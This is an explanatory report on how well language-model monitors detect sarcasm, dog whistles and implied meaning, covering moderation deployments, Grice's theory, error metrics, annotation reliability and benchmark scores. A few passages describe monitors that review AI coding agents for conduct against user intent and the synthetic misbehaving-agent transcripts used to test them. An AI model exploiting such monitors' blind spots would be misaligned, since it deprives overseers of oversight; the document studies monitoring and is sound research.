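# Can language model monitors decode irony, dog whistles and implied meaning?

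## What a monitor has to work out beyond the words

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A monitor is a language model that reads text from people or other AI systems and flags what needs attention, such as a threat, a scam or a sign that an AI system is ignoring its instructions. It is usually a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to label or score text. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

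Some harmful text is easy to recognise from its wording, for instance when it contains a slur, but sometimes the wording is harmless and the reader has to infer the harm. People insult each other with sarcastic compliments, or use an ordinary word that has a different meaning within a small group. A monitor that relies on wording alone will miss these cases, but it will flag a lot of innocent text if it treats all text as if it had a hidden meaning.

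### What goes in and what comes out

A monitor usually receives the text to judge and instructions on what to look for. A simple case is Karg's *Would it stay up?*, a public demonstration of how a model applies the hate speech rules of nine platforms. The model takes a policy in plain language and a piece of content, then answers one yes-or-no question about the content and gives its confidence. Some platforms' rules allow milder measures than removal, such as a label or reduced reach. For those platforms, Karg asks the model about each measure separately and shows the most severe one that applies.

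Other monitors return scores, and they often work in a chain. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes the system that the delivery company DoorDash built for its chat messages. Fast, cheap models handle the obvious cases, and an LLM scores the more nuanced ones along several scales. This saves money, but a hostile remark in friendly words may look like an obvious case and never reach the LLM.

The largest deployments are on social media. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement on its apps to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Later in the year, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that the share was to reach nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. According to WYSU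 (2025), Meta also lets LLMs clear some posts that it is "highly confident" break no rules, so that reviewers can spend their time on likelier violations. A missed insinuation is more serious in that role, because reviewers no longer look at cleared posts.

Sources disagree about whether these systems can handle implied meaning. Meta says they can understand changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. But the example in its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) is a fake sporting goods shop, which the AI detected from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, none of which is coded language. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists among the well-known risks of LLMs in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that they "struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". Meta employees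 also told the Guardian that the AI has a hard time with nuance, particularly outside English, and often takes down posts that should stay, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

Monitors also read what other AI systems write. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with some independence. After a session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agent's tool use and the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before its answer. It checks for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. The material is very different from a Facebook post, but here too a model checks text against a set of instructions and selects what a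 person should see.

### A sarcastic remark and a coded one

Suppose a software update takes a company's website down for an hour, and a colleague writes to the engineer who released it: "Nice of you to test it first."

Taken literally, the sentence means that it was kind of the engineer to test the update before release. Everybody in the conversation knows that the site has just gone down, so hardly anyone will read it that way. The colleague means that the engineer did not test the update, and that there was nothing nice about it. This is irony, which conveys something other than the literal meaning, and often the opposite. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, in this case the engineer. The remark also implies that the outage was avoidable and that the engineer is to blame. To infer this, a reader has to know what tests are for, because reversing the literal meaning is not enough.

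The same seven words would be sincere thanks if the engineer had tried the update on a spare server and so kept a one-hour outage from lasting a day.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer infers it from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves", which the hearer understands as "no". Researchers who build datasets sometimes have people write the unsaid claim as a plain sentence, called an implied statement, which then serves as a label. The implied statement for the remark about the outage might be "You did not test the update, and the outage is your fault."

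*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". To many readers "cosmopolitan" means something like "worldly", but to some antisemites it means "Jewish". A dog whistle is an expression like this, with an innocent meaning for most readers and a second, often hostile, meaning for an in-group. Dog whistles are one kind of coded expression, which is any word or sign that people use in place of another to keep outsiders or filters from recognising what they mean.

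The outage remark gives the reader a reason to look for another meaning, because praise makes no sense after a failure. But the sentence about the cosmopolitan experiment makes sense as it stands. Even a reader who was sensitive to tone and knew every fact about the occasion would not get from "cosmopolitan" to "Jewish" without having met the association before. The sentence echoes a 2019 speech by the US senator Josh Hawley. Mendelsohn and colleagues write that many listeners would take Hawley to be criticising well-travelled people, while others recognise an attack on Jews. Hawley never said "Jewish", so he can reject the accusation, and no one can tell from the wording alone whether it is true.

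### Grice's account of implicature

The word "implicature" comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Conversation, as Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, describes it, is normally a joint effort, and people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice calls this the Cooperative Principle and spells it out in maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so.
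- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, sometimes so blatantly that they cannot be trying to deceive anyone. Grice calls such blatant violations flouting a maxim. The hearer still assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and asks what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense. In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about it. They can see that A does not believe this, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean some closely related claim, and the closest is the opposite. The outage remark works the same way.

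Grice says that to work out what a speaker implies, a hearer needs the meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that speaker and hearer share all this and know or assume that they do. A monitor is in a weak position on the later items because it may see a single post without the thread around it, and the writer usually wasn't addressing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example of missing context. Don, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard, tells Carla, a dispatcher in sunny Denver, that "the weather's lovely". If Carla has no other news of the weather where Don is, she may take him at his word and expect the truck on time, even if she understands irony well.

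Grice considers a case in which two adults talk in front of a child. One is deliberately obscure, "though not too obscure", so that the other adult will understand and the child will not. A monitor reading coded posts is roughly in the child's position.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" implies a refusal, but can cancel it by adding "but I might be able to leave early". Context can do the same without any added words, as when the engineer really did test the update. A monitor therefore can't rely on a list of phrases to work out what is implied, since the same phrase may carry the implicature in one place and lack it in another. A speaker who uses a dog whistle can say afterwards that only the literal meaning was intended, but if the denial is insincere, the in-group has still received the message.

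Two well-known weaknesses of Grice's account matter for monitoring. First, it assumes that speakers are cooperating, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many conversations are not cooperative. An interrogator would be foolish to assume that a prisoner is being helpful, and people who joke are not trying to inform anyone. Such speakers still imply things. A defendant who answers a question about the bank robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" implies an alibi, perhaps a false one. Second, an obviously false remark may show that the speaker means something else without showing what. The remark could be ironic or metaphorical.

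### Four steps at which a monitor can fail

The monitor's task divides usefully into four steps: noticing that something is left unsaid, working out what it is, attributing it to the right person, and deciding whether to flag the text.

An implied meaning is easier to detect when the text clashes with the facts, as in the outage remark, provided the monitor has information about the outage. The cosmopolitan experiment contains no such clash. A monitor can also infer a hidden meaning where there is none, for instance when a travel writer calls a port city cosmopolitan.

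A monitor that detects an odd remark may still infer the wrong meaning, and sometimes there is no single right one. In an example from Grice, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended, which leaves the implied meaning indeterminate.

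Attribution means working out whose view a sentence expresses. A reporter who quotes Hawley's call to end the cosmopolitan experiment is not making that call, and neither is a user who repeats the phrase to make fun of it. The paper by Mendelsohn and colleagues quotes the sentence and explains its antisemitic meaning. A monitor that decoded the sentence correctly but ignored attribution would flag the paper as hate speech.

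Whether to flag a statement depends on the policy as well as the meaning. Karg has the model judge the same statement against 29 versions of the platforms' rules, dating from 2022 to 2026. Because the statement stays the same, a change in the verdict reflects a change in the rules. The outage remark is sarcastic and a little unkind, but for most policies it is an easy case and should stay up.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. If a monitor passes a post about "the cosmopolitan experiment", the model may have failed to recognize the code or mistaken the phrase for a quotation, or the policy may simply allow it. The remedies also differ. A glossary would help with an unrecognized code, but not with a model that confuses quoting with endorsing, and it might make that problem worse.

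### Measuring the errors

The common measures all start from a count of right and wrong decisions. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts read that are harmful, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the monitor misses, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Even with an FPR of 5%, more than a third of the flagged texts are harmless, and precision would be lower if harmful texts were rarer.

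F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful texts that the monitor catches (80%, or one minus the FNR). It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 leaves out the 855 harmless posts that the monitor correctly did not flag. Accuracy includes them and comes to 93.5% here, only 3.5 points above the 90% that a monitor would score by never flagging anything.

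Many monitors give each text a score, and their operators choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor with a high AUC can still make many errors if its operators choose a bad threshold.

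Published figures often leave out the counts needed to calculate these measures. heise online reports that in Meta's internal tests, its system made 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If the reviewers had been finding 50 of every 100 violations, 10% more would be 55, and the FNR would fall from 50% to 45%. If they had been finding 90, 10% more would be 99, and the FNR would fall from 10% to 1%. The averages also don't separate out sarcasm or coded language.

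OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors for AI agents on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harmful action a misbehaving agent might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts before a reviewer sees them, so the whole system may have a higher false negative rate than the monitor alone.

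Each of these measures also requires someone to have sorted the texts into harmful and harmless beforehand. Meta, for example, compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a reasonable standard for slurs, but experienced reviewers may well disagree with each other about whether an insinuation is harmful.

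## How people label implied meaning, and how far the labels can be trusted

A benchmark is a set of texts with recorded answers that researchers use to score a model. For implied meaning, the answers usually come from annotators, a few people who read each text and label it. A model that disagrees with the annotators counts as wrong, even when they misread the text.

### Writing down the unsaid claim

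*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) starts from the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners take this to mean that women candidates are less qualified, although the speaker hasn't said so. To record such inferences, Sap and colleagues paid crowd workers to fill in up to seven fields for each of 44,671 social media posts. The last column below gives the labels for a joke about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names.

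| Field | What the worker records | Possible answers | Label for the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Whether the post could offend anyone | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Intent | Whether the author seems to have meant to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | no |
| Lewdness | Whether the post has sexual content | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Group implication | Whether the post targets a group and not just an individual | yes, no | yes |
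| Targeted group | Which group | free text | Korean folks |
| Implied statement | The stereotype, as a short plain sentence about the group | free text | have weird names |
| In-group | Whether the author seems to belong to the group | yes, maybe, no | no |

Workers answer the group question only if they think the post may be offensive, and they write implied statements only if they name a group, so a worker who misses the insinuation writes nothing about it. The sarcastic remark about the website outage would get no implied statement either, because its target is one engineer.

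None of the seven fields records who holds the implied view. The writer of one post says that all-female casts are bothersome, but that the hundreds of films without any female characters went unnoticed. The implied statements that workers wrote for it include "women aren't good actors" and "women can't be in leading roles". The post can also plausibly be read as mocking people who complain about all-female casts. If so, the workers identified a real prejudice but attributed it to the writer instead of the people being mocked.

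ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, took tweets from the accounts of US hate groups and filtered out the openly abusive ones. In the first of two labelling stages, three crowd workers sorted each remaining tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets and at least two agreed on 95.3%, so about half got their label by a two-to-one vote.

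The second stage sorted the 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets by type:

- White grievance: the majority is the real victim of racism.
- Incitement to violence: praise for hate groups and their ideologies, or displays of their unity and power.
- Inferiority language: one group is worth less than another.
- Irony: sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group.
- Stereotypes and misinformation: a group goes with crime, terrorism or the like.
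- Threatening and intimidation: this includes threats to a group's rights and opportunities.

ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants over seven practice batches because crowd workers had agreed on these types less than 30% of the time. The assistants reached moderate agreement and then divided the tweets among themselves, so most of these labels are one person's judgement. The assistants also discarded 756 tweets (15%) that they decided were not hateful after all.

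After adding more examples of the rarer types, the researchers had two annotators write a target group and an implied statement for each tweet. For a tweet beginning "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere", one annotator wrote "minorities want to take over the world". On its own, the sentence is a demographic forecast, and the annotator's interpretation is plausible mainly because of the surrounding context.

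Labels can change a lot when annotators see more of the context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes an experiment in which Menini and colleagues had annotators relabel an existing dataset with the surrounding conversation in view. The share of posts labeled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A monitor that cleared the posts no longer labeled abusive would look too lenient if scored against the old labels.

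### What the author meant and what readers took it to mean

For sarcasm, researchers can also get the label from the person who wrote the comment. Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this tag to find 1.3 million sarcastic comments among 533 million. They then read 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments. The "/s" meant something else in only 1% of the tagged comments, but 2% of the untagged ones were clearly sarcastic. Since only 0.25% of all comments carry the tag, untagged sarcastic comments outnumber tagged ones by about eight to one. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) estimates that about 11% of sarcastic comments are tagged. That estimate is based on the ten untagged comments found to be sarcastic, and sampling error alone means the true share could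 be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

Commenters tend to leave out the tag when they think their sarcasm is obvious, so the tagged comments are mostly ones they expected some readers to misunderstand. Researchers still treat the tag as the correct answer. The sarcasm task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for LLMs, draws on this corpus. It includes only longer comments, because many shorter ones make sense only with the image or article they respond to.

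For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written. The users also explained the sarcasm and rephrased the sarcastic tweet to make the same point without it. One tweet thanked a writer for "being so entertaining" at a book signing. Its author explained that the writer had berated them in front of the audience for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch. A reader who wasn't there would have little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

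For about a tenth of the tweets, Oprea and Magdy compared the author's label with the majority vote of three outside readers:

| | Readers say sarcastic | Readers say not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 | 372 |

The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets. They took 111 tweets as sarcastic, but the writers had meant 50 of those sincerely. If we treat the readers as a monitor and the writers' stated intent as the truth, the monitor has an FNR of 30%, an FPR of 13% and a precision of 55%.

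*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) describes a corpus in which people wrote replies to imagined situations and later rated how sarcastic their own replies were. Outside readers rated the same replies. The writers called 31% sarcastic and the readers 34%, but they didn't necessarily pick the same replies. Models trained to predict the readers' labels were more accurate than models trained to predict the writers' labels. This is unsurprising, because readers and models work from the same text, while writers also know what they were thinking.

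*Reactive Supervision* (Shmueli, Ku and Ray, 2020) uses Twitter conversations to label both intended and perceived sarcasm. A reply such as "I was only being sarcastic" marks the writer's own earlier tweet as intended sarcasm, while "She was just being sarcastic" marks someone else's tweet as perceived sarcasm. In hand checks, at least 97% of the labels were correct. But 9,065 of the 10,300 tweets with intended sarcasm had drawn a reply from someone who missed it, so the collection heavily over-represents misunderstood sarcasm.

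The label a monitor should match depends on its job. Oprea and Magdy suggest using the author's intention when the goal is to find out what people think, and the ways different audiences might read the text when the goal is to detect hate speech. Someone who uses a dog whistle can deny its hidden meaning, so researchers turn to experts instead, as Mendelsohn and colleagues did with a glossary that pairs each dog whistle with its hidden meaning. A glossary labels expressions rather than individual posts, so somebody still has to decide whether a given post uses "cosmopolitan" in the coded sense.

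Even trained annotators have difficulty labeling sarcasm. For *Sarc7* (2025), four of them sorted sarcastic lines from television series into seven types and found brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm the hardest to label consistently.

### How agreement can be 0.85 and 0.34 at the same time

Researchers usually support their labels by reporting how often annotators agree, but the figure depends heavily on the formula. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures with follow-up remarks that cancel them. Two trained linguists first judged whether the proposed implicatures in one batch were plausible. (The counts add up to 54, although the paper gives the size of the batch as 53.)

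| | Second linguist: plausible | Second linguist: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| First linguist: plausible | 43 | 4 |
| First linguist: implausible | 4 | 3 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which they gave the same answer:

p_o = (43 + 3) / 54 ≈ 0.85

Two people who both say "plausible" most of the time will often agree by luck. Each linguist said it for 47 of the 54 items. If they had answered at random at that rate, the expected agreement would have been:

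p_e = (47/54)² + (7/54)² ≈ 0.77

Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.852 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.34

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) replaces the expected agreement with 0.5, its value when two answers are equally common:

PABAK = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1 ≈ 0.70

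If the linguists had still agreed on 46 items, but on 23 of each kind, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would also be 0.70. The gap between 0.34 and 0.70 therefore comes entirely from the shortage of implausible items.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues wanted to know whether their implicatures were sound, and the high figures help answer that. The low figure matters more for monitoring, where the aim is to find the rare category. Of the 11 items that at least one linguist called implausible, both linguists called only three implausible. If the label had been "harmful" instead, the two experts would have agreed on 85% of all items but on only about a quarter of those that either of them thought harmful.

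Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. If the linguists had agreed on two more implausible items, it would have risen to 0.56.

The same thing happened in Social Bias Frames, where workers agreed 94% of the time on whether an author belonged to the targeted group. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two annotators, was only 0.17 because about 5% of the answers were "yes". Workers agreed less often on offensiveness, 76% of the time, but alpha was higher, at 0.51.

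### One label or every annotator's

When annotators disagree, most benchmarks keep the majority's answer, because a monitor has to either flag a post or leave it and because a vote cancels out individual mistakes. In a test by Khodak and colleagues, five people tried to pick which of two comments had been tagged as sarcastic. They were right 81.6% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time.

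Supporters of perspectivist annotation argue that a vote also discards real differences in how people read, so they keep every annotator's label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition on four datasets that keep these labels. They included Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm corpus and MultiPICo, which has 18,778 posts with replies in nine languages. About five people judged whether each MultiPICo reply was ironic, and the dataset includes their age, gender, nationality and ethnicity.

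Suppose three of five annotators call a reply ironic. If the majority label is the target, a system that answers "ironic" is right. The competition scored systems in two other ways. In the first, the target is the 60% to 40% split, so a system that predicts 90% to 10% has an error of |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. In the second, the system predicts each annotator's answer, and its score is the share it gets wrong.

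Some evidence suggests that readings vary with background. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. Indians and Americans disagreed more than people of the same nationality did. The Indian annotators also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did, which suggests that they were less sure rather than that they shared a different reading. In the LeWiDi competition, one team gave its model the annotators' backgrounds and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most.

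Sap and colleagues warn that biased labels can teach a model to associate a dialect with toxicity, and that words such as reclaimed slurs can be less offensive when a member of the group uses them. Of their annotators, 82% were White and 4% were Black. Each post had three annotators. If they were assigned at random, only about one post in nine would have had at least one Black annotator, and about one in 200 would have had the two needed to form a majority.

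A few datasets deliberately recruit annotators from the groups concerned. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses one of these, HS-Brexit, in which Muslim immigrants living in the UK and other UK residents labelled tweets about Brexit.

Such comparisons need many annotators. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used three per country and cautions that this is too few to link disagreement to particular traits. A lone dissenter may also have simply misread the text. Even so, keeping every label is better than keeping only the majority label, which can be calculated from the votes but doesn't show how they split. The split matters when judging a monitor, because disagreeing with a three-to-two majority is much weaker evidence of a mistake than disagreeing with five annotators who all agree.

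### When a language model supplies the answers

Human annotation is expensive and slow, so researchers now often have language models write the test items, label them or grade the answers. This can make the evaluation circular, because if a model misreads an implication and its reading is recorded as the correct answer, similar models that make the same mistake are marked correct.

For *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) had GPT-4o invent situations for 300 everyday questions and write the comment each question implies in that situation. For example, when a timid guest asks a host beside a draughty window "Don't you feel cold?", the implied comment is "Please close the window." They then had 62 people choose the implied comment from five options, and kept the 819 items on which at least four of five people agreed.

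People chose the same answer as GPT-4o on 67% of these items. They agreed with it on 27% of the 400 hardest items and 94% of the rest. Arai and Ren deliberately included many disputed items, and estimate that agreement would be 81% under ordinary sampling. At that rate, about one in five of GPT-4o's answers would have contradicted what readers understood without the human check.

The four-out-of-five rule removes the items that people dispute, so the remaining items are clearer than ordinary conversation. The readers could also choose only among comments that GPT-4o had written, so a meaning that none of those comments expressed could not become the answer.

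Language models have a mixed record as annotators. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.65 between GPT-3.5 and human annotators on evaluative language, but also earlier work in which implicit evaluation had the lowest agreement of any label. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) used GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 to label speech transcripts. On a dataset with human labels, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 67%, averaged over sarcastic and non-sarcastic lines. People then settled the cases where the two models disagreed. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may label better, but reviewing only the disagreements misses texts that both models get wrong in the same way.

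A model can also be asked to label text as a particular kind of reader would. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* describes experiments in which the prompt describes the annotator, for instance as a Muslim immigrant, and the model labels HS-Brexit tweets. Its labels may reflect a stereotype of how such a person reads, and checking for this requires labels from real members of the group.

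Free-text answers are hard to grade. ElSherief and colleagues scored generated implied statements by their word overlap with the annotators' versions. For the tweet about white people losing their majority, their model wrote "whites have been driven out of the country", which shares few words with the annotators' "minorities want to take over the world" but expresses a similar grievance. They acknowledge that such scores may understate the model's performance. An LLM judge can compare meanings instead, but if it is built on the model that wrote the answer, it may well mark that model's misreadings as correct.

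Human spot checks help most with common errors. Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts carry a hostile implication and a model misses half of them. A random check of 200 posts would include about four hostile ones, of which the model would have missed about two, so the labels would look 99% correct. It is better to have people who haven't seen the model's answers check the flagged posts and the passed posts separately. Khodak and colleagues found the untagged sarcasm by checking the two groups separately, and even a sample of 500 untagged comments contained only ten cases.

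## Inferring what a speaker implied in conversation

Large language models infer what a speaker meant about as well as people do when the exchange is short and the reply has one obvious point. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and a group of people interpreted implied intent. GPT-4o's interpretations were close to the group's on all three kinds of message tested, while smaller models agreed with people less.

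In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) gave 15 models short dialogues and asked them to choose the best of five interpretations. When the reply was in words, OpenAI's o3 was right 96% of the time and people were right 99% of the time. But Phi-3-mini, a very small model, got every item right, so these items can't have been hard.

The same models did much worse when the reply contained no words. In one item, A asks for help moving house at the weekend and B's whole reply is "...", which people take as a refusal. Across silences, emojis and gestures, o3 fell to 73% and GPT-4o from 82% to 46%, while people still scored 91%. Silence was the hardest, and the models averaged 45% on it. Most wrong answers described what had happened without interpreting it, for example that A asked a question and B didn't respond. The models date from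 2024 and 2025, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped considerably. Still, a monitor reading a group chat will have to interpret many replies that consist only of an emoji, such as an eye-roll.

### The same question in different situations

DRInQ makes the task harder by keeping the question fixed and changing only the situation. For this benchmark, Arai and Ren had GPT-4o invent situations for everyday questions. For example, a stern father who asks "Have you done your homework?" when his daughter is playing a video game means that she should stop and do it. A panicked student who asks classmates the same question means "I haven't finished mine." A teaching assistant who asks it after just noticing that the wrong assignment went out means that nobody was supposed to do it.

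The model receives the question with one of these situations and picks the implied comment from five options. The wrong options are the literal meaning and comments that would fit the same question in other situations. The model therefore can't find the answer from the question's wording and has to identify which details of the situation matter.

Arai and Ren report the main results for the 400 hardest items, on which guessing would score 20%:

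| | Accuracy on the hard items |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 88% |
| o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 45% |

The paper's introduction reports 76% for GPT-4o and calls it the best model, but the detailed results, averaged over three runs, contradict this. The table above uses the detailed results.

A gap of more than 20 points between people and the best model is not typical of conversation, because Arai and Ren picked items where annotators had disagreed with one another or with the comment that GPT-4o originally wrote. If other models tend to read situations as GPT-4o does, they will also get many of the items wrong where people contradicted GPT-4o. Arai and Ren also required four of five annotators to agree, which may inflate the human score. If they scored those same annotators, the human average could not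 have been below 80%.

GPT-4o reached 82% on all 819 items, including the easier ones. This is hard to reconcile with its 62% on the hard items, because it would have needed to get practically all of the other 419 right. The size of the ordinary gap is therefore uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than the gap on the hard items.

### Recognising an implicature and giving it up again

The situations in DRInQ were written to point towards a particular meaning, which real conversations often don't. ImplicatureX, the dataset by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, contains both kinds of material, in four groups:

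- Scalar (46 items): "Some places really nail them for tax" implies that not all places do.
- Discourse (31 items, from newspaper articles): a passage reports extensive research on the Fuji apple and new strains that age as well as Granny apples. It implies that Fuji apples now last as long.
- Made-up dialogue (144 items): asked "Do you need help with anything?", someone replies that C was looking for someone to do a certain job. This implies that the first speaker could do it.
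- Real conversation (50 items, from recorded telephone calls): "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker plays golf near home.

In the dialogue about C, the follow-up that cancels the implicature is "Though they must be done by now."

The model answers whether the implied belief is true or false, and the researchers estimate the probability it gives to each answer. Write b for the belief, c for the context, u for the remark and v for the cancelling follow-up. The three measures are then:

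- Recognition: P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u). After the remark, the model finds the belief more likely true than false.
- Cancellation: P(b | c, u, v) < P(b | c, u). The follow-up makes the belief less likely.
- Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item.

Suppose a model gives the belief a probability of 0.8 after the remark and 0.6 after the follow-up. It passes all three tests, although it still rates the belief as probably true. A model that goes from 0.3 to 0.2 passes the cancellation test but fails the belief update test, because 0.3 is too low to count as drawing the implicature.

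The next table gives recognition scores. For the rows marked "without", the researchers removed the context and the remark and asked the model only whether the belief was true.

| | Scalar | Discourse | Made-up dialogue | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
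| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, without | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-5.4 Thinking matches people on scalar and discourse implicatures. In their results, it scored lower than people on both, though on discourse the difference was only two items out of 31. Other models do match people on these implicatures. Gemma 3 27B got every scalar item right, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better than people on discourse.

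The rows marked "without" show that some of these scores mean little. Llama 3.3 70B got every scalar item right without seeing any of the conversation. An inference such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is likely to be true whatever the speakers said. On the made-up dialogues, Llama did better without the conversation than with it. But seeing the conversation nearly doubled GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on made-up dialogue and more than doubled it on real conversation, so that model was using what the speakers said.

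On real conversation, most of the larger models scored around or below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. But the researchers consider every implicature in the dataset sound, so "true" is always the right answer, and a model that always said "true" would score 1.00. The smallest model tested, Qwen 3 0.6B, scored 0.00 in all four groups, with and without the conversation, because it never favoured "true". The answer key also explains how Gemma 3 4B, a small model that leans towards "true" whatever the input, could beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on real conversation.

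These scores measure only recall. GPT-5.4 Thinking missed 56% of the implicatures in real conversation, perhaps because it was cautious and not because it was guessing. The main test can't measure its false-positive rate, which is how often it would accept an implication that nobody had made.

The comparison with people is also inexact, because people and models were held to different standards. People rated each belief from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' usual rating. Half of the items each person rated came with a cancelling remark, which lowered the usual rating and made it fairly easy to exceed. For a model to be counted as recognising an implicature, it had to rate the belief as more likely true than false.

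Cancellation scores on the 50 real conversations look even worse for GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

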